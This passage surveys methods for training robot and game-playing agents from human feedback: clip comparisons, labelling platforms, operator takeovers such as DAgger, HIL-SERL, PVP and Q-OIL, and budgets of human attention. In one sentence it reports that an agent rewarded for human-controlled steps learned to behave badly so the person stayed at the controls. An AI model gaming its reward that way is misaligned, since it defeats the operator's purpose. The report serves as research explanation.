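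*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) replaces the sum with regret, which measures how much a clip worsened the agent's prospects compared with acting perfectly. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, which gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. This model fitted people's preferences better than the sum did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's preferences fit the model instead, using interfaces that display each clip's score or regret and training that teaches people to judge by it.

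### Reusing experience when the reward changes

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh steps and then discard them. This avoided a problem with replay buffers, which store each step with its reward, because here the reward comes from a model that keeps changing. Suppose the maze agent entered the eastern corridor when the model valued that move at 0.8, and the participant's later answers lowered the value to 0.1. With a replay buffer, the agent would continue to learn from the old reward of 0.8.

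*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changed. The move into the corridor now counts as 0.1, no matter when the agent made it. This requires only extra computation and makes all past experience usable again. With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE's agents walked and ran as well as agents that received the true reward. A version of the 2017 method was given more answers but performed worse than its counterpart trained on the true reward.

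PEBBLE also changed what people see first. An untrained robot twitches on the floor, and it is hard to say which of two twitches is better. PEBBLE therefore has the agent explore first without any feedback, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show more varied behaviour. Poor exploration limits any method that relies on comparing clips, because people can only compare things the agent has done. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is very hard to explore, Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone and needed recordings of human play.

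In PEBBLE's trials with people, the authors answered the queries themselves. They taught one simulated robot to backflip with 50 comparisons and another to wave a leg with 200. A third robot had earned the maximum score under its standard reward function by walking on one leg, and 200 comparisons taught it to use both legs. The backflip took far fewer comparisons than the 900 used for one in 2017, but the set-ups differed and each group judged its own success.

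Later systems have largely kept PEBBLE's relabelling and tried to make feedback more efficient in other ways, including by changing the interface. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents an interface that lets people compare groups of behaviours on a chart. Experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time than when comparing pairs, but the interface took longer to learn and required more concentration.

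### Labelling platforms and who has tested them

Researchers often use simulated teachers because, as *B-Pref* (2021) explains, nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what the agent has learned. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024, in which fewer than half had been tested on people other than their authors. Several groups have built software to make such tests easier, but most of it has had little testing with people.

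In 2017, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an implementation of the original loop for other labs in fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. It contains a reward model, an example agent and a web page for comparing clips. The sample command specifies 175 comparisons before training starts. The release did not include any results from participants.

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lets people compare clips, but also rate an episode, correct an action, demonstrate a better one or highlight the important parts of a picture. The platform can train an agent during the session, but Metz and colleagues prefer to use recordings made in advance, because live training needs careful synchronisation. They can imitate progress by showing recordings of increasingly skilled agents. Using recordings makes studies easier to repeat, but a participant's answers no longer influence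 what the agent does next. Metz and colleagues had not yet tried the platform in a large study when they published the paper.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) has much more human data. About 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics labelled behaviour in 30 tasks. In a driving task, their answers agreed with the authors' 98% of the time, after the workers had seen five worked examples and the program had filtered out unreliable labels. The filter checks answers against the authors' own, so it accounts for some of that agreement.

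Agents trained on the workers' comparisons did about as well overall as those trained on a simulated teacher's. In three driving tasks, the agents trained on the workers' comparisons succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the simulated teacher and 70% for a reward function with many hand-tuned parts. In Atari, the clear advantage from the workers' labels was in Breakout, with 33.5 points against 3. Yuan and colleagues report a consistent advantage across five Atari games, but in Boxing and Pong the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

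All those agents learned from fixed recordings, so the workers had finished before training began. Yuan and colleagues demonstrate live use only once, with a simulated walker that learned to do repeated front flips from 200 human comparisons. The program added 20 pairs of clips to a queue every 10,000 steps, people answered whenever they liked, and the reward model was updated after every 50 answers, for four updates in all. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it can't show whether answering during training helped.

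Later research has reused the labels, however. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a simulated teacher for its main results and the Uni-RLHF workers' answers for its test with real people. Researchers can use these answers to measure how well an algorithm copes with human inconsistency, but not to find out how people would respond to the agent that the algorithm produces.

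*Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026), the newest of these platforms, places a heat map under each clip to show which parts of the picture influenced the agent's decision. In principle, this could expose an agent that is doing the right thing for the wrong reason. With human participants, training pauses until their answers arrive, unlike in the 2017 design, where it continued while people compared clips.

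Chouliaras and colleagues report that Themis's reward models matched or beat the true reward in three Atari games, and that the platform can handle 1,000 users. The comparisons came from a simulated teacher that never made a mistake, and the users were scripted bots that logged in, played the videos and clicked. The server's median response time was under a tenth of a second at peak load. No one has yet tested whether the heat maps help people choose the better clip.

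## Taking over the agent's controls

A participant who takes over the controls can show the agent what to do in the situation where it needs help, whereas comparing two clips only teaches it which attempt was better. The takeover can also stop a mistake before it does damage, and its timing shows when the agent was going wrong. Algorithms for learning from takeovers differ mainly in whether they use the participant's actions, the timing of the takeover, or both.

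### Teaching the states the learner visits

The simplest way to learn from someone's actions is to copy them. In behavioural cloning, a program records what an expert did in each situation and trains a policy to predict those actions. This works as long as the policy stays in situations the expert also encountered. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. When the policy ended up against an obstacle, it had no example of how to get away, and Mario often stayed stuck. More recordings of the planning program didn't help, because it never got stuck.

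Small errors can add up in this way. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encountered, and an attempt lasts $T$ steps. One mistake can lead somewhere unfamiliar, where the policy goes on making mistakes. If $J$ is the total cost of an attempt, with each step costing at most 1, then the policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

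If mistakes didn't cause further mistakes, the extra cost would be only about $T\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues cite an example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, it gives about 29 mistakes instead of 1.

Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), asks the expert about the situations in which the learner ends up. In the first round, the expert acts and the program trains a policy on the recording. In later rounds the policy acts, and the expert says what they would have done at each step. The program adds these answers to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy. The behaviour in round $i$ is a mixture:

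$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$$

At each step, the expert's action takes effect with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action $\hat{\pi}_i$ otherwise. This probability starts at 1 and then falls, often straight to 0. With enough rounds, the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss.

Ross and colleagues tested this with a person steering a kart around a track that floats in space. Policies trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps they learned from. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off.

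DAgger asks people to do something awkward, though. When $\beta_i$ is 0, the person turns the wheel and nothing happens. When it lies between 0 and 1, control switches back and forth at random, which feels like a delay in the steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer well only when they can feel the vehicle respond, and that drivers may overcorrect otherwise, as pilots sometimes do. In their human-gated version, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until they hand it back:

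$$a_t = \begin{cases}\pi_H(x_t) & \text{during a takeover}\\ \pi_N(o_t) & \text{at all other times}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that reaches the vehicle, $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $\pi_N$ is the learner's. The human responds to the full situation $x_t$, while the learner has only its observation $o_t$. The program trains on the human's actions during takeovers and ignores the learner's actions between them.

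Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid. Each began with a policy trained on 10,000 recorded human actions, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, perhaps because the driver's answers got worse as the learner took more control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and behavioural cloning's had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to support a firm conclusion. They add that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger quickly enough to react.

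### One takeover and five learning rules

Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket. At step 11 of an attempt, the plug touches the wall beside the socket, and the arm presses against the wall for ten steps without making progress. At step 21 a human operator takes over, lifts the plug away, moves it sideways and pushes it in at step 25. The environment gives a reward of 1 for inserting the plug and 0 for every other step, and the discount rate is 0.9.

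HG-DAgger copies the operator's five moves. With a standard loss for imitation, the program adjusts the policy to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=21}^{25} \log \pi(a^H_t\,|\,s_t)$$

where $a^H_t$ is the operator's move at step $t$. The loss falls as those moves become more likely. The agent learns nothing from the ten stalled steps or from the fact that the plug went in. If the operator lifted the plug higher than necessary, the agent learns to do the same.

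HIL-SERL, the system of Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treats the operator's moves as experience for off-policy learning. For every stored step, whoever chose the action, it reduces

$$\left[\,Q(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a')\right)\right]^2$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is a move that the current policy would make there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher values. Once the agent can finish the job from beside the socket, the operator's first move is worth $0.9^4$, or 0.656. The press at step 20 only wasted a step, so it is worth $0.9^5$, or 0.590. The ranking is right, but the gap is small. At a discount rate of 0.99, which is common in robot training, the two values would be 0.961 and 0.951, and errors in the network could easily hide the difference.

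Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that learning is slow because the reward from a successful human takeover also raises the estimated value of the mistakes that made the takeover necessary. Their algorithm, PACT, finds the steps before a takeover where the robot lost progress and lowers the value targets for those steps.

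RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) learns from the timing of the takeover instead of its content. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, ignore the task's reward and set

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The press at step 20 earns −1, and the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The operator's moves don't have to be good. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is a poor example to copy, but the timing shows that something had already gone wrong. In simulated tasks, where a program played the expert, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variant, and its lead grew as the expert got worse. The weakness is that any behaviour the operator tolerates earns 0, so an arm that hovers harmlessly near the socket isn't penalised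 until the operator loses patience and takes over.

In PVP (proxy value propagation), the takeover is a judgment on two actions, the one the person made and the one the agent would have made in its place. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, pull the value of the human's action $a^H$ towards 1 and that of the agent's action $a^A$ towards −1 by reducing

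$$\left[Q(s,a^H) - 1\right]^2 + \left[Q(s,a^A) + 1\right]^2$$

The usual off-policy update, with the reward removed, then spreads these values to the other steps. Peng and colleagues also tried giving +1 as an ordinary reward for every human step, but the agent learned nothing useful. It could collect the most reward by always behaving badly, which kept the person at the controls.

PVP's labels avoid that problem but create a smaller one in the socket example. At step 21, pressing gets a value of −1 because the operator overruled it. An almost identical press at step 20 gets a target of 0.9, because the operator let it go ahead and it led to a state where a move worth 1 was available. Peng and colleagues assume that people approve of whatever they don't interrupt. This assumption is more reasonable in their driving tasks, where a person has to react at once, than for an arm that someone has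 been watching for ten steps.

Q-OIL, from Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, keeps the task's reward and adds a bonus $b$ for steps during a takeover. It trains two value estimates, or critics, towards different targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}} \leftarrow r + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

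The policy follows the optimistic critic $Q_{\text{opt}}$, with a mild additional pull towards copying the operator. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which contains no bonuses, so the bonus can't raise the value of earlier steps. With a single critic and a bonus of 0.1, the operator's five steps would add about 0.37 to the value of the press at step 20, even though that press only brought the operator in. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a single-critic version in simulation, and performance fell as the bonus increased. With two critics, performance stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5.

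With the same bonus of 0.1 for Q-OIL, the rules lead to roughly these values for the two moves:

| Algorithm | Operator's first move (step 21) | Agent's press just before it (step 20) | Uses the task's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copied, no value | Ignored | No |
| HIL-SERL | 0.656 | 0.590 | Yes |
| RLIF | 0 | −1 | No |
| PVP | About 1 | About 0.9 | No |
| Q-OIL | 0.756 | 0.590 | Yes |

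How people usually rescue an agent also affects what it learns. HACO, a driving method described in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), uses a constraint to discourage the agent from relying on the human, and HACO made training safer than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But people usually rescued the car by slowing down, and the trained agents drove slowly and kept yielding at intersections.

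### Training a robot arm in an afternoon

HIL-SERL is best known for its results on physical robots. Much of that success depended on preparation that has little to do with the learning rule.

The operator first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed, pulled and twisted in three dimensions. About five minutes of this produces some 200 camera images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these images then decides whether an attempt has succeeded, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and supplies the only reward for completing the task. Next, the operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. A network already trained to recognise objects processes the camera images, so the agent doesn't have to learn to interpret them from scratch.

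During training, a low-level controller limits what the arm can do in contact with objects, so that a random move doesn't break anything. The system keeps two replay buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the agent's own experience. The operator's steps during a takeover go into both, while the agent's steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so twenty demonstrations and a few dozen takeovers still supply at least half of each batch after the agent has made thousands of attempts.

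Luo, Xu and colleagues report that agents improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot alone. They warn against long takeovers that repeatedly complete the task, especially early on, because the agent then overestimates the value of its situation and training becomes unstable.

Researchers tested HIL-SERL on tasks that included inserting memory cards into a computer, assembling an IKEA shelf, using two robot arms to fit a car dashboard, and flipping an object in a pan. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt around pulleys. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each of 12 tasks. This is a remarkable result for such delicate work, although 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

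Imitation learning succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, so HIL-SERL improved on it by 101%. On ten of the tasks, the imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. On the other two, pan flipping and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, correcting the arm in mid-movement was impractical, so those policies learned from demonstrations alone. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation learning. Discounting in reinforcement learning favours finishing sooner, whereas imitation learning does not train a policy to work faster than the person it copies.

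Luo, Xu and colleagues tested how much the takeovers contributed by training agents without them on three tasks, giving these agents 200 demonstrations instead of 20 to compensate. The success rate stayed at 100% for pan flipping, but fell from 100% to 48% for memory-card insertion and from 100% to zero for the dashboard task.

### Why HIL-SERL did worse elsewhere

HIL-SERL has performed much worse in studies that used it as a baseline for newer methods. Liu and colleagues compared it with PACT on five robot tasks. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing two cables, and gave every method the same 20 demonstrations. The table shows each method's average success rate without human help.

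| Comparison | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | The new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's own tests, 12 tasks | 49.7% (two tasks with demonstrations only) | 100% | – |
| PACT, 5 tasks | Not tested | 58% | 82.5% |
| OHP-RL, 3 tasks | 34% | 50% | 79% |
| ReF-HIL, 5 tasks | 42% | 5% | 96% |

In the ReF-HIL comparison, HIL-SERL's success rate never exceeded 16.7% on any task, and it failed every attempt to insert a plug or route the cables. Teegavarapu and colleagues also report that HIL-SERL failed to learn within their training budget, both in simulation and on a real arm.

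The amount of training is part of the explanation. Teegavarapu and colleagues allowed at most about 10,000 steps for most robot training, which is about 17 minutes of movement at ten steps per second, the rate in the ReF-HIL experiments. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, so a comparison on that timescale ends at about the length of HIL-SERL's shortest original runs. Copying people also produces results sooner than learning values does, which is consistent with HG-DAgger's lead over HIL-SERL in the ReF-HIL tests.

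Training time can't fully explain the results, however. In the PACT comparison, HIL-SERL trained for an average of 81 minutes per task. On the assembly task it trained for 143 minutes, as long as most of its original tasks had needed, and reached a 10% success rate.

Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that HIL-SERL makes too little use of successful human experience when it learns values. As in the maze, the reward for success has to spread backwards through the value estimates before it can guide the early steps of a long task. They examined this on a 57-step cable-routing attempt. After five minutes of training, a version of their system without extra guidance gave reasonable values to steps near the end but badly underestimated the early ones. Its estimates were off by 0.648 on average, compared with 0.136 for the full system.

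ReF-HIL's remedy is to learn a separate value estimate, $I(s)$, mainly from successful human demonstrations and takeovers. The agent's own estimate for the same recommended action, $B(s)$, then has a floor, because the program penalises it only when it is too low:

$$\left[\max\left(0,\; I(s) - B(s)\right)\right]^2$$

The system also lowers the value of up to ten of the agent's steps before each takeover. It draws a "fence" around the actions people have taken. The agent can look for better actions inside the fence without any penalty for differing from the person, but updates pull it back if it goes outside. Removing the value guidance cut success at cable routing from 95% to 46.7%. The fence also helped with cable routing, but the agent learned gear assembly better without it.

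OHP-RL treats each takeover as a preference between the operator's action $a^H$ and the rejected action $a^A$. It moves the policy's action $a$ towards one and away from the other by reducing

$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a - a^H\rVert - \lVert a - a^A\rVert\right)$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ is large where the operator's action still has a higher estimated value than the policy's, and shrinks once the agent has caught up. To test the method with vague help, Mo and colleagues had the operator only move the arm to safety, without steering it towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate at moving the sandbag dropped from 68% to 52%, while that of SiLRI, which relies more on copying the operator, dropped from 66% to 30%.

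These explanations are plausible, but each comparison also used a different robot, different tasks and a different operator. Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted HIL-SERL's public code to a different arm and controller. The developers of each new method, including HIL-SERL when it was compared with HG-DAgger, presumably knew best how to tune their own system. HIL-SERL's results range from 98% at pressing a bell to zero at inserting a plug, so the published rankings are weak evidence for choosing a method for a new robot unless the set-up is similar.

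The operator may also account for some of the difference. HIL-SERL works best with brief, specific corrections, and in its original tests the need for takeovers fell to zero. In the PACT comparison, the operator controlled 47% of HIL-SERL's steps. This could have contributed to the poor results, since long rescues inflate the agent's value estimates, or the operator could have taken over so often because the agent wasn't learning.

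### When people take over and how well they steer

Researchers usually develop these algorithms with a program in the operator's place, because real sessions are slow. The program needs a rule for when to take over. In RLIF's simulations, for example, the program usually took over when the agent's action was clearly worse than the expert's according to a value estimate. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked such assumptions against real people before designing Q-OIL.

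The researchers recruited eight people with experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which about 40,000 were takeovers. To judge the moves, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it performed well, and used its value estimates as a reference. The reference value $V^*(s)$ is higher when the state $s$ is closer to success.

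The quality of the agent's latest action barely predicted whether a person would take over. By the reference values, actions were about equally good just before a takeover and at other times. But progress over the preceding $k$ steps, $\Delta_k = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, tended to level off or fall before people stepped in. Similarly, the operator at the socket tolerates any single press but takes over after ten in a row.

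This finding may partly reflect the instructions given to participants. The paper describes them as taking over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, but they may have been told to do so when they were introduced to the study.

The participants' steering was also far from perfect. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each move by dividing the number of steps left to the goal afterwards by the number left after the best move, so a perfect move scores 1 and worse moves score higher. The average was 1.91 in people's demonstrations and 3.16 in takeovers. In 83% of takeovers, the robot advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal. Even so, every participant's moves were better than the robot's more often than not, in 52% to 70% of corrections depending on the participant.

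Takeovers probably score worse than demonstrations because they begin with the gripper already in the wrong place. Some of the gap may also be an artefact of the measure. The reference policy learned one way of doing each task, so a person who grasped the object from the other side could lose points for a strategy that works well. The agents' final policies also often preferred different actions from those the operators had shown them, although both usually succeeded. This is a reason to use takeovers as hints about where to explore, as Q-OIL does, rather than as moves to copy exactly.

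From these data, they built a simulated operator that takes over with probability

$$\Pr(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases}p_1 & \text{when } \Delta_k < \delta\\ p_2 & \text{when } \Delta_k \ge \delta\end{cases}$$

where $p_1$ is the higher of the two probabilities.

The best-fitting model looked back $k = 9$ steps and had a threshold $\delta$ of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the model reacts when the robot has gone backward in the task, not when it has only stopped. The simulated operator makes its corrections with a half-trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70% of the time.

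The model predicts individual takeovers poorly. On data it hadn't seen, it identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of single actions identified 45% of those moments, and 11% of its predictions were correct.

The model did better at predicting which algorithms would work with people. Four participants trained agents with six algorithms on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with their simulated operator, the six algorithms ranked in the same order. Older models of the operator gave different rankings. HIL-SERL moved up when the operator took over at random, and HG-DAgger moved up when it took over after single poor actions. The test was small, with two tasks and six algorithms, two of them versions of Q-OIL, but it shows that an unrealistic simulated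 operator can make the wrong algorithm look best.

Q-OIL performed best with the four participants and needed fewer takeovers than the other methods. One operator also used it to train a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. HG-DAgger was competitive in simulations with a perfect expert, but Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest experts, so it suits the kind of steering the eight participants provided.

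The bonus's effect is meant to fade as the agent improves, because takeovers become rarer and make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer. But old takeovers stay in the buffer with their bonuses, and their share falls only if training continues well after the operator has stopped helping. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.025 in their simulations, compared with a reward of 1 for success, so any remaining bias is probably small.

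### Correcting large pretrained models

The agents described so far all began with little more than a few demonstrations of one task. Robotics companies and laboratories now also train vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Such a model can already attempt many tasks, and human takeovers help correct its mistakes.

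Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, does this with a method called RECAP, which it presents in *π\*0.6* (2025). The company first trains a general model on existing data with reinforcement learning. For each new task, it then runs the model on real robots and collects both the robot's independent attempts and people's live corrections. From this experience it estimates the advantage of each action, the same quantity that COACH's designers found in people's scores. During further training, the model receives the advantage as an extra input:

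$$\pi(a\,|\,o, A)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes and $A$ is the estimated advantage. The extra input marks which attempts were clumsy and which were good, so the model can learn from both. When the robot is working, its operator asks for actions with a high advantage.

With RECAP, the model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Those gains come from the independent attempts and the corrections together, so we can't tell from them how much the people contributed.

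Retraining a large model after every few corrections would be slow, so Teegavarapu and colleagues leave it unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. The large model plans 32 movements at a time, and the small one corrects them in groups of eight, using fresh camera images. A person watches a pair of arms that mirror the robot's, and can grab them at any moment to take over.

They tested Q-OIL on two tasks that require both arms, after training the large model on 25 demonstrations of each. In one, the robot had to stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and insert a bottle. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour the beans into a beaker. The comparison method also combined reinforcement learning with copying the takeovers, but lacked Q-OIL's bonus.

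| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 attempts | 18.1% with Q-OIL, 25.2% without |
| Pouring coffee beans | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 attempts | 10.7% with Q-OIL, 23.8% without |

Both methods became much better than the original model at picking up the bottle and handing over the test tube. They differed in the final step, at the pocket or the beaker, where Teegavarapu and colleagues think the bonus kept the robot exploring close to what the operator had shown it. The difference was large in the backpack task, but in the coffee task it was only seven successes against three.

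## Deciding when a person is needed

While Q-OIL was learning to put a bottle into a backpack, the operator controlled 18% of the training steps. The operator also had to watch the other 82%, because there was no other way to detect when the robot needed help. One person can watch one robot this way for an afternoon, but not a hundred robots, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce the human attention each robot needs. How well they have succeeded depends partly on what they measure.

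### Measuring human effort

Robot studies often report the share of steps under human control, but this doesn't show how often the robot interrupted the operator, which is measured by the number of takeovers. Papers rarely report operator minutes, which can cover everything a person does, including watching, waiting and putting objects back between attempts. Researchers can also divide a result, such as the number of completed tasks, by the human effort it took.

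Two methods can rank in opposite orders under these measures. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. They compared their algorithm, also called ThriftyDAgger, with the older SafeDAgger. Both call the operator automatically. SafeDAgger calls when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the operator's. The table covers 10,000 training steps for each algorithm and leaves out the demonstrations recorded beforehand. The two rows on operator time are calculated from the rows above them.

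| | SafeDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 334 | 84 |
| Steps under human control | 1,540 (15%) | 4,153 (42%) |
| Operator time if each takeover costs 5 extra steps | 3,210 steps | 4,573 steps |
| Operator time if each takeover costs 20 extra steps | 8,220 steps | 5,833 steps |
| Success of the finished policy without help | 24 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

SafeDAgger required much less steering but interrupted the operator four times as often. Hoque and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the operator's burden:

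$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

Here $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average number of steps the operator steers each time. The two burdens are equal when $L$ is about 10.5 steps. An operator who is already looking at the robot probably loses less than that, which favours SafeDAgger. Someone who has to put down other work could easily lose more.

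The comparison is clearer when gain is measured per unit of effort. A policy that only copied demonstrations, with 1,317 extra demonstrated steps instead of takeovers, also succeeded 24 times out of 100. SafeDAgger's 334 interruptions therefore achieved no more than a slightly longer recording session would have.

### Who calls for help

In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over. On the ring task, the operator steered for 1,705 steps but had to watch all 10,000. If the agent instead asks for help when it is uncertain, the person can do something else in the meantime, but an agent that is confident but wrong won't ask. A teacher program can also monitor the agent and step in when it predicts a large loss, though it must already be good at the task. Taylor and colleagues consider it an open question when each side should start the exchange, since the learner has better information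 about its own uncertainty and the teacher understands the task better.

Research on action advice, in which a teacher tells the agent which action to take, makes the limit on help explicit. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives every teaching task a finite budget of advice, and the teacher's decisions can depend on how much of it is left. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two simple rules for spending it. Early advising gives advice at every step until the budget runs out. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters, usually measured as

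$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the teacher's estimate of each action's value. The teacher gives advice if $I(s)$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the maze agent reaches a junction where the best exit is worth 0.6 and the worst 0.2, and later a spot where all its moves are worth between 0.45 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the teacher speaks up only at the junction.

Early advising is simple but a strong baseline. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that good early steps that include rewards give the agent more stable targets for its value estimates. Randomly timed advice works much less well. In a grid world, *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) found that 5,000 pieces of it did no better than none, while the same budget helped with every other rule, including asking when uncertain and asking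 in unfamiliar situations. An agent can also make a budget last longer by reusing old advice, an approach that *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) traces through earlier work.

Some of these budgets are too large for people. The 2020 experiments allowed up to 250,000 pieces of advice, which would take a person 69 hours at one per second. Importance advising also requires the value of every action, which a person can't report. The experiments are better evidence about when to give advice than about how much a person would need to give. Taylor and colleagues caution that methods tuned on automated teachers may need changes for human teachers.

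### Robots that call an operator

ThriftyDAgger calls the operator when the robot's situation is either new or risky. To measure novelty, it trains five copies of the policy on different samples of the human data and checks how much their proposed actions vary. To measure risk, it estimates the probability that the current policy will reach the goal, with later success counting for less, and subtracts it from 1:

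$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}_{\text{goal}}(s,a)$$

The robot needs both measures because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For example, the operator's demonstrations all include the moment when the ring meets the cylinder, but a small error at that point can wedge the ring against the side.

The operator sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets each of the two thresholds at the level that only 1% of the states visited so far have exceeded. The robot gets control back once its proposed action is close to the operator's and its risk is below the median. The budget limits how often control passes to the operator, but not how long the operator then has to steer. The strict condition for returning control explains the high share of human steps in the table.

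On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded 73 times out of 100, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. But ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many human steps to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that the program picked better moments for help than a person would. Without either the novelty rule or the risk rule, ThriftyDAgger's success fell to 49.

The stronger evidence comes from a study in which 10 people supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer takeovers, participants played a card-matching game between the robots' calls for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and participants found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched all three robots constantly, but the robots still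 completed only 5.1 tasks, so constant watching was a poor use of a person's time even with just three robots.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, considered the larger problem of $M$ supervisors sharing $N$ robots that all use the same policy. They measure the expected return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}\right]$$

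Human time includes only the steps supervisors spend helping, measured in hundreds. If 10 supervisors help 100 robots for 5,900 steps and the robots complete 600 tasks, the score is $0.1 \times 600/60$, or 1. If another 10 supervisors joined and did nothing, the score would double. The measure works for comparing algorithms with the same number of supervisors, but a company deciding how many to hire would also need to count the time supervisors spend waiting.

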